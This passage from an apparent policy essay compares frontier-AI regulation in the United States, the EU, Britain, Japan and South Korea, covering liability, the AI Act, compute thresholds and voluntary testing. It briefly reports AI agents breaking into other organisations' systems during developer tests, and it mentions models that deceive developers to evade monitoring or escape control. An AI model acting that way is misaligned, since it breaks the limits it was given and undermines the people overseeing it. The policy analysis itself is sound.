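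Critics objected more to the pre-emption than to the duties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one and prevent states from responding to new dangers. The example of Illinois supports his argument, since the state added an audit that New York had dropped. The draft would keep a version of that audit, but states could not add further improvements until the three years had passed.

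Senate majority leader John Thune, a Republican, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee responsible, negotiated a draft AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would let the government block certain unsafe models, though a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. It would also require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would override state AI laws.

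Their main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. The choice matters because a power to block products has little effect without an accepted test, as Carpenter and Ezell argued. Since *Loper Bright*, the bill would also have to expressly authorize the agency to define "unsafe", or judges would define it.

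The House draft would have state attorneys general enforce companies' duties, while the Senate draft would let companies sue the government over a blocked release. The Senate's duty of care could also help injured people sue developers. That depends on its wording, which negotiators had not published by mid-September, because a bill can create a duty while denying private citizens the right to enforce it.

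Congress had passed neither proposal when Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections. Any bill still pending lapses in early January 2027, when the new Congress takes over and Thune and Cruz lose control of the Senate's agenda. According to Transformer's post-election analysis, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

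Kagan's argument suggests that a Democratic Congress might want to give state attorneys general or private citizens the power to sue, because the duties it wrote would otherwise be left to a Republican president's officials to enforce. Trump would have equally good reason to refuse to sign a bill that included that power.

### The asbestos precedent

If Congress remains deadlocked, injury lawsuits will be one of the main ways to make AI companies pay for harm. The United States relied on lawsuits in the same way for asbestos. Manufacturers had evidence by the 1930s that asbestos damaged workers' lungs, but regulators did little for decades. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld an award to Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, ruling that the manufacturers should have warned him. Hundreds of thousands of people then sued.

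*Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a RAND study by Stephen Carroll, Deborah Hensler and colleagues, reports that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims against at least 8,400 companies by the end of 2002. Defendants and their insurers had spent about $70 billion on these claims.

| Where each $100 went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Claimants, after their legal costs | $42 |
| Claimants' lawyers and related costs | $27 |
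| Defendants' legal costs | $31 |

The claimants' share was about $29 billion, an average of roughly $40,000 for each person who had filed. An insurance scheme would also have had running costs, and would still have needed someone to decide which workers were ill because of asbestos. Even so, the lawsuits were an expensive way to compensate people, because more of the money went on the dispute than to the injured.

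More than 70 of the companies had gone bankrupt by 2004, including the largest manufacturer, Johns-Manville. A trust took over its debts to injured workers but soon ran short of money. By 2001 it was paying claimants 5 per cent of the value it assigned to their claims. Lawyers looked for other companies to sue, some with only a slight connection to asbestos.

The source of the harm was relatively easy to identify in these cases. Asbestos causes almost all cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, so doctors could connect the disease to its source decades later. Garcia had a similar advantage because her son's conversations survived. But the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may not know that one was used.

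American courts are also badly suited to near misses. A person who has only faced a higher risk of harm usually can't win damages in federal court. If a model escaped its developer's control and engineers shut it down just in time, there might be no one who could sue. State incident reporting helps because the duty to report doesn't always depend on an injury. California, for example, requires developers to report models that deceive them to evade monitoring, if the deception substantially raises the risk of catastrophe.

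The damage from the largest accidents could also exceed any company's ability to pay. California's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage, which is two years' revenue for the smallest company subject to the full law. A developer worth $10 billion has no more to lose in court from a $100 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does the least to deter the worst outcomes, unless the law also requires insurance or safeguards in advance.

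Litigation is also slow. Almost two years passed between Sewell Setzer's death and the settlement with his family, which is quick for a case of this kind. An AI company may release several new models in that time, and its lawyers can argue each time that the fault no longer exists. Asbestos companies, by contrast, sold the same material for decades, so a judgment about an old exposure still applied to their current products.

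But the asbestos lawsuits forced companies to pay for the damage, and they also did things that regulators had failed to do. They brought out letters from the 1930s in which company executives discussed keeping the dangers quiet, and they made asbestos so expensive to sell that most American manufacturers gave it up. The EPA tried to ban nearly all asbestos products in 1989, but the industry sued, and an appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991. That ruling helped keep chrysotile, the last type still in use in the country, legal until the agency banned it in 2024.

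Chatbot lawsuits offer the same kind of access to company records, though settlements often end it before the public learns much. The right to sue also lets people act when officials won't. Garcia could question the company's conduct without first persuading Congress or an agency to act.

The state frontier laws preserve only part of this advantage. If an attorney general ignores a violation, nobody else can sue for the penalty. But California's law leaves existing rights to sue untouched. Somebody injured by a frontier model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim there, and could try to use the developer's published framework as evidence of the precautions it promised.

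## The European Union: detailed rules and a central AI Office

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a single AI law and a central office that enforces the part on frontier models. The AI Act, published in July 2024, relies on detailed written duties and officials who apply them, so it is mainly an example of bureaucratic legalism. People can complain to an authority about a violation, but the Act creates no right to sue a developer for damages. This roughly fits Kagan's argument, given the EU's fragmented authority and uneven trust. The rules for the most powerful models are less typical of bureaucratic legalism, because they depend heavily on a text that officials negotiated with the companies.

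### From a general aim to specific duties

The EU's AI Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Officials can't enforce an aim that broad, so the Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few uses, places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other systems alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed this approach in 2021. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which have no single use to classify.

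| Part of the Act | Example | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Manipulating people or scoring them unfairly | Do not sell or use | 2 February 2025; new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The model behind a chatbot | Document the model; manage risks if it is among the most powerful | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
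| Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell people that AI is involved | 2 August 2026; machine-readable marks for older systems from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Software that ranks job applicants | Control risks, keep records, allow human oversight | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | A safety component in a lift | Much the same as for high-risk uses | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

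Even the specific duties leave a lot undefined. Software that ranks job applicants must have "an appropriate level of accuracy", but a developer can't tell which test to run or what error rate would pass. Technical standards are supposed to specify these details. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce them, and committees of engineers and other specialists, many from industry, write them. Once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that a company following it complies with the requirements of the Act that it covers.

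The EU has long regulated machinery and toys this way, but the AI standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the two standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on how a company manages quality, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

This delay was one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The EU's governments gave final approval to the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, 2026), six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

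### A code written with the companies

The Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that can generate language and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

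The Act states each of these extra duties in a sentence or two. The Code of Practice fills in the details for now, since the Commission has not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and about a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civic groups, could comment on successive drafts. Model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters.

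Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, so it has to show in some other way that it complies. Signing the Code gives a company less legal protection than following a standard would, because only following a standard creates a presumption of compliance.

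Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing risks and sends it to the Commission's AI Office. The framework must cover four risks: help with biological and similar weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer also sends the office a report on each new model and must report incidents quickly, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

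Like California's law, the European Code relies on a framework that the company writes itself. The Code prescribes more of the contents, but it still lets developers set the level of risk they will accept, subject to some conditions. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office is therefore enforcing definitions it has little power over. Companies partly decide what counts as safe, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make companies easier to compare without dictating what they choose.

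The EU's approach combines legalism with consensus. Britain's pollution inspectors also settled requirements in talks with industry, but often in private and without environmental groups. The drafters of the Code published their drafts and consulted a much wider range of people. A company that ignores the Code is still subject to a statute with large fines.

### What the AI Office can do

For the first year after the duties for general-purpose AI models began, the Commission could not enforce them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, called supervision during that time "very cooperative" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

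Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate models, either itself or through outside experts. If it finds a problem, it usually holds a structured dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that companies can be fined for misleading answers and refused access as well as for violating their main duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

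The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Cornelißen reports that they went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that were not already talking to the office informally. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

By then several developers had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' systems. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, says the office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still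 described the Commission as questioning them. The Commission had not announced a fine or a recall.

This record is too short to show how strict the office will be. It began with conversation and made formal demands when that produced too little, which is how consensual regulators often use their legal powers. It also has practical reasons for caution, since only 34 of its 145 staff work on its regulation and compliance team. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, so a large fine on an American AI company would probably strain relations with the United States too.

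### Are American rules stricter in practice?

Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, argue that the EU has chosen the wrong regulatory style for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The EU tries to foresee all the risks and cover them with a single set of rules, which is then hard to adapt. They also doubt that the AI Act can be enforced well enough to protect human rights. American legislators act once a danger is visible, usually in one state or one sector, and other states can copy what works. Harcourt and colleagues conclude that this piecemeal approach is "more stringent in practice" because it is easier to enforce.

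In the University of Exeter's announcement, *EU's AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, Claudio Radaelli named deepfakes, election integrity, content labelling and individual rights as areas where American rules are more concrete and binding. Philipp Trein said that adjusting the EU's rules in response to evidence had already proved harder than repealing parts of them. The announcement calls this a "rigidity trap".

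Enforceability is part of stringency in this argument. That is reasonable, because a demanding rule protects nobody if companies can safely ignore it, but the conclusion then depends on how each side enforces its rules. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models were at most a few months old when the study appeared. In an earlier conference abstract, *A Question of (Regulatory) Style?*, Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein were more cautious and said that much would depend on how the EU implements and enforces the Act.

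Their point about learning has good support. American states have enacted about 150 AI laws out of nearly 1,200 bills, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Illinois adopted California's template and added an outside audit within a year. The EU, by contrast, mostly changed the dates of its high-risk rules and left their content alone. Raposo, who thinks those rules demand too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that Brussels only gained time.

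But the same amendment shows that the EU can respond to a new harm. Around New Year 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. European legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent, and it took effect on 2 December (EUbusiness, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force*, 2026). The American approach was faster, as Minnesota's ban took effect a few months earlier, but the European ban covers 27 countries and carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. The two systems differ fairly little on deepfakes, which are one of Radaelli's own examples.

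The EU's rules for frontier models are probably at least as strict as American ones. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million under the AI Act, while California's law allows at most $1 million per violation. The Commission can also inspect a model or order its withdrawal, which California can't do under its law. The Commission may use its powers timidly, but state attorneys general have no record yet of enforcing the frontier laws, and two of the three state statutes have not taken effect.

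Colorado's 2024 law was the closest American counterpart to the EU's high-risk duties, but the state replaced it after xAI sued and before it took effect. Companies could delay a rule in court as easily as citizens could enforce one. The EU has also delayed its high-risk duties for a long time, but the delay has a fixed end date and the main duties remain in the law.

The best evidence for Harcourt and colleagues' argument comes from cases where individuals are injured. Megan Garcia could sue Character.AI under ordinary product liability law, and the AI Act offers a family in her position nothing comparable. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI. A 2024 directive partly fills the gap by requiring member states to treat software as a product in their liability laws by 9 December 2026.

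Since Garcia's case relied on an older law, a fair comparison should count Europe's older laws too. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. No American regulator had done anything similar by then.

On the present evidence, American law does more for people who can show a specific injury, while EU law demands more of frontier developers. How well the US can learn also depends on states being free to experiment, and both main federal proposals would restrict that freedom.

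### Thresholds that age

The charge of rigidity is most convincing where the law contains a number. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model by 10^26 training operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A common approximation for language models is

Operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × amount of training text

Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. Doubling the amount of text would put the model above the threshold. Further training after this first stage adds to the total.

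Legislators chose these thresholds on the assumption that the most capable models would be those trained with the most computation. Better training methods weaken that link. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's weights for each token. By the formula above, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's tests the model performed close to the leading American models of the time.

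A law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations could miss some of the most capable models in the world. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is more likely to include them, which gives the supposedly rigid European law an advantage over the newer American ones in this respect. DeepSeek's model, however, would have fallen below both thresholds. Exact coverage also depends on how operations are counted, since California includes later training of the same model.

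The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations will also become outdated. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years, roughly the time between the Act's publication and the start of enforcement against model providers. After that, new models with the same ability would fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware would let companies far behind the frontier exceed it, and they would have to carry out expensive risk assessments for fairly ordinary models.

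The Act provides ways to correct for this. The Commission can change the threshold without passing a new law, although Parliament and the member states can object. It can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the systemic-risk group because of its abilities or number of users, and an independent panel of 60 experts can alert it to such models. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong in the group. In California, by contrast, the technology department must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

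These corrections require the AI Office to notice a powerful model that its developer had no duty to report. A threshold based on measured abilities would track the danger more closely, but a company would have to test a model before it knew whether the law applied. The tests would also need to be replaced regularly. Computation may still be a useful first filter if officials revise the threshold often and don't treat a model below it as safe.

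The Act's assumption about when regulation should begin may also be out of date. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. A toy can't hurt a customer while it is still in the factory, but in the incidents now under investigation, AI agents reached other organisations' systems from inside their developers' own tests. Euronews reported doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. The Commission maintains that the Act already gives it the powers it needs. If a court disagreed, legislators would have to amend the Act itself, which takes much longer than changing a threshold or updating the Code.

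### The precedent of privacy law

Slow enforcement adds to the problem of ageing rules, because regulators may reach a decision after the product has changed. The EU has already had this problem with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. The regulation is the same in every member state, but national authorities enforce it. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its European headquarters leads the case. For Meta and several other American technology companies, that country is Ireland.

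On the GDPR's first day, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept the use of their data for advertising. The complaints went to the Irish data protection authority, which more than three years later circulated a draft decision. The draft accepted Facebook's main legal argument and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for giving users unclear information. Other national authorities objected, and the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board, where all of them are represented. The board rejected Facebook's argument and required a much larger fine.

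In January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints, the Irish authority announced fines of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram. Meta then changed its legal justification for the advertising twice within the year, which led to new disputes. A frontier developer might replace its main model several times during a case of that length.

Italy could act against ChatGPT much faster than regulators could act against Meta because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time, so no other country's authority had to lead the case. The detailed text of the GDPR was the same in both cases. In the Meta case, the other authorities had to wait more than three years for Ireland's draft decision, and settling their disagreement with it took more than another year. The EU has since adopted a regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border privacy cases, normally between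 12 and 15 months.

The AI Act avoids such disputes over frontier models by making the Commission the only enforcer of the rules for them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. OpenAI therefore can't choose a friendlier national regulator for ChatGPT. But a single enforcer can become a bottleneck, as Ireland did, if it has too few staff or is reluctant to confront important companies.

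National authorities will still enforce most of the high-risk rules, such as those for a hiring tool that one company builds and hundreds of employers use. They don't all have to wait for the developer's home country to act, and the Act sets time limits for settling disagreements between them. These rules should prevent an exact repeat of the Facebook case. It is less clear that the authorities will be ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their main point of contact, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The postponement gives the others until December 2027 to prepare for the high-risk duties.

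## The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea: guidance, negotiation and light statutes

If talks with a developer fail, the European Commission can fine it hundreds of millions of euros. Britain and Japan have no fines for developers that neglect the safety of a powerful model, and South Korea has small ones that it isn't collecting yet. All three governments rely mainly on companies to cooperate willingly, as consensual regulators usually do.

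### Why companies cooperate

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the bottom, where an inspector explains what is wrong and persuades the company to fix it. A company that ignores the inspector gets a warning, then a fine, and eventually loses its licence. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that officials persuade best when they have a severe penalty in reserve and rarely need to use it.

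The political scientist John Scholz had already modelled this relationship in 1984 as a repeated game. A company can save money today by hiding a problem, but it may lose the regulator's trust for years. In a simplified version, *s* is the extra yearly cost of strict supervision, *p* is the chance that the regulator discovers a hidden problem, and *δ* is what £1 next year is worth to the company today. If discovery leads to strict supervision in every later year, then hiding a problem costs the company on average

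Expected loss = *p* × *s* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Suppose strict supervision costs the company £2 million a year, *δ* is 0.9 and the regulator discovers a quarter of hidden problems. The expected loss from hiding a problem is £4.5 million, so even without a fine the company will admit the problem unless hiding it would save more than that.

Officials who understand the technology are harder to fool, which raises *p*. The threat of a harsher law raises *s*, and so does the risk to a company's reputation if customers and other regulators would hear about the problem. Repeated dealings matter because a company that expects to leave the country next year loses little by angering its officials.

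Foreign AI developers have weaker reasons to cooperate than a local factory does. They can serve British or Japanese customers from data centres abroad, and their most important relationship is usually with their own government. If officials can't do them much harm through strict treatment, *s* and the expected loss are both close to zero.

### Britain's sector regulators and the missing bill

A 2023 white paper from Britain's Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, in their own fields. The paper created no new duties for companies. The Labour government has kept this approach. In an answer to the House of Lords, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said existing regulators would oversee most AI systems "at the point of use".

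Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is devoted to it. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, for example, the financial regulator can question the bank about its decisions and the data protection regulator can ask how it handles applicants' information, but neither supervises the company that built the underlying model.

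Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, mentioned such legislation but did not list an AI bill. Ministers hoped to publish one around the end of the year, then delayed it while they considered how the new Trump administration would react. In mid-2025 they delayed it again in favour of a broader bill. Breese (2026) described the government in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* as still unable to agree in October 2026 on how far the rules should go.

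Parliament has been pressing for a decision. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, called for an AI statute and a single independent regulator with power to punish violations. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes requiring companies to get advance approval for some high-risk uses and making some other uses illegal. Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), adds that developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their models. In the loan example, the bank would be liable for a flaw that only the developer could have found.

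In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion about frontier models. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in British oversight. Officials have no statutory power to obtain a model, require a report after an incident or stop a release. The committee was also concerned that when the government's testers and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company decides.

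### Access by invitation

Voluntary access to models worked well for the AI Security Institute for more than two years. Anthropic gave it the first Mythos model in April 2026, and The New York Times reported that no other government organisation outside the United States received access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Companies have a practical reason to cooperate with testers who find faults their own staff missed. Several other countries' institutes and some independent testers use the AI Security Institute's free testing software, Inspect.

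The arrangement became less reliable in September 2026. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the institute for testing, although similar American organisations had access. The British government did not criticise the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, a spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and that it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

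On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released several more models. The White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from the British institute until American officials finished their own review, according to a Politico report described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official justified the request partly by saying "they're American companies". Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access after 17 days.

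Good relations with the developers could not have prevented this. Both companies had cooperated with the institute for years, but neither could easily refuse a request from the government that controls their exports. A British law requiring access might not have prevented it either, because the companies could then have faced conflicting instructions from two governments. But Britain could at least have made access a condition of selling the models to British customers.

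### Burnham's principles and Reynolds's warning

The AI Security Institute's expertise influences the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November, the day after the institute wrote to him, he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham quotes the institute's view that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though its experts were "highly uncertain".

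Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), it would commit governments to keeping AI under human control, making developers disclose risks and incidents, letting independent experts check safety, and directing AI towards beneficial uses. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to reach agreement at the summit that November. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about a British AI bill, indicated that common principles should come first. He accepted that some safeguards might be needed before the summit, but the government has set no date for a bill.

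The G20 includes both the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, so the compact would reach companies that Britain can't easily regulate alone. Including both countries would also make it hard to negotiate. Hours before Burnham first called for global standards at the United Nations in September, President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported.

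Some in the British government want more than voluntary testing. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said developers should have to open their models to independent researchers before release, much as aircraft makers and drug companies submit to safety checks. The next day Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a British law on testing. He told the BBC that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to foreign models, including those it needs to defend itself, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) states his position more bluntly in its headline.

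Reynolds's concern about dependence is reasonable, but Britain can also lose access to AI models without passing a law. When the US Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable in June 2026, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. It disabled both models for everyone, including British users, until the controls ended on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey.

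His remarks also weaken the threat of legislation, on which consensual regulation depends. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in August Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing but refused to rule out legislation. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that the "full range of potential interventions" was still under consideration. A developer might have taken that as a reason to stay on good terms with the institute, but it has less reason to worry now that another minister has explained on television why Britain can't risk acting alone.

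### Japan's administrative guidance

Japanese ministries have long asked companies to do things that no law requires. Lawyers call this administrative guidance. It can be a formal recommendation, a warning or an informal conversation with an executive, and the company is legally free to refuse.

Refusing a ministry's request used to be risky, because the same ministry often controlled something else the company needed. During a recession in 1965, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry asked steelmakers to reduce production voluntarily. When Sumitomo Metal refused, the ministry threatened to restrict the company's imports of coking coal, which is needed to make steel. Sumitomo soon gave in.

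Japan limited this kind of pressure in 1993 by passing an administrative procedure law, which forbids officials to treat a company worse for declining their guidance and lets the company ask for the guidance in writing. Trade liberalisation had also removed many of the import controls that ministries once used as leverage. Administrative guidance is still common, but officials have fewer ways to press companies to follow it.

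The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, continues this tradition. It created a national AI headquarters led by the prime minister and requires businesses to cooperate with government measures. The government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, advise the companies responsible and inform the public. Companies that refuse to cooperate face no penalty, so they mainly risk bad publicity. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, describe the Act as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties.

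The government had an early chance to try this approach in October 2025, when users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 made large numbers of clips resembling famous anime characters. The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright, and a minister suggested that the government could use the new Act if the company failed to respond. OpenAI promised copyright owners more control over how people could use their characters. But it also faced pressure from Hollywood and the risk of lawsuits in the United States, so the Japanese request may not have made much difference.

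Japan chose such a mild law despite low public trust. Consensual regulation depends more directly on officials and companies trusting each other, and in Japan they have decades of practice at that. The government also worried more about slow adoption than about reckless use, which gave it a reason to avoid heavy penalties. In a survey for its 2024 white paper on communications, only 9 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46 per cent in the United States and 56 per cent in China.

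### South Korea's statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI and to label realistic artificial images, sound and video. Companies that provide AI for "high-impact" uses, such as hiring, lending and medical care, must manage the risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain important results.

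Developers of the largest models must also identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. An implementing decree applies these duties to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations that also meet criteria on how advanced and risky they are. When the law took effect, the ministry said it knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all these conditions.

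The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company and order it to correct a violation. The largest foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea so that officials have someone to contact. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. That is 0.003 per cent of a year's sales for a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, one of the thresholds at which a foreign provider needs a representative. In 2021 the country's privacy regulator fined the start-up behind the chatbot Lee Luda more than three times as much for misusing people's private messages.

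The government also promised not to collect fines under the Act for at least a year. It opened an advice desk for companies and said it would normally investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths. Many companies needed the time. Shortly before the law took effect, the industry group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 AI start-ups and found that only about 2 per cent had a proper plan for complying.

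| | United Kingdom | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal basis | Existing laws, applied by sector regulators | AI Promotion Act | AI Basic Act |
| Duties for the most capable models | None specific to them | Cooperate with government measures | Manage risks and report to the science ministry |
| How officials get information | Voluntary access to models | Requests, with no penalty for refusal | Can demand documents and inspect companies |
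| Maximum fine under an AI law | No such law | None | 30 million won, not collected before January 2027 |

Japan and South Korea both chose to pass a statute, five months apart, but only the Korean one includes orders and fines. One possible explanation, based on Kagan's argument, is that South Korea elects its president and legislature separately. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, when mistrust between the legislature and the president was extreme.

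The contents of the Act do not fit that explanation very well. A mistrustful legislature would probably restrict officials with detailed rules or let citizens enforce the law in court. Instead, the Assembly let the executive set the computing threshold and many other details by decree, and 260 of the 264 members who voted supported the Act. The Act also contains a great deal of industrial policy, including support for data centres, training data and small companies, so both supporters of the AI industry and people who wanted safeguards had a reason to vote for it.

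A scandal and a broader change in Korean law probably matter too. In the summer of 2024, news that teenagers were making sexual deepfakes of their classmates caused a national outcry and increased support for labelling rules. Arrington, who has studied South Korea and Japan, credits activists and their lawyers with moving both countries towards more formal regulation. But Korean civic groups complained that the AI Basic Act did too little for the people whom AI systems affect, so they were hardly the main influence on it. On this evidence, the Act is mostly a development law with modest safeguards, and South Korea's approach is closer to Japan's in practice than the Act's statutory form suggests.

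The Act is also a partial test of Reynolds's warning. South Korea has a smaller population than Britain and depends heavily on American models, yet it passed a law that covers foreign developers, and they did not leave. OpenAI opened an office in Seoul in September 2025, nine months after the vote. This shows that a country of that size can legislate without losing access, at least when the law requires little of developers. A compulsory test before release would be a much bigger requirement, and no country of similar size has tried one on frontier models.

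### The Fukushima inquiry

Officials who depend on an industry's cooperation may come to see its problems as the industry does. Scholars call it capture when a regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. The best-documented case in Japan is the regulation of nuclear power.

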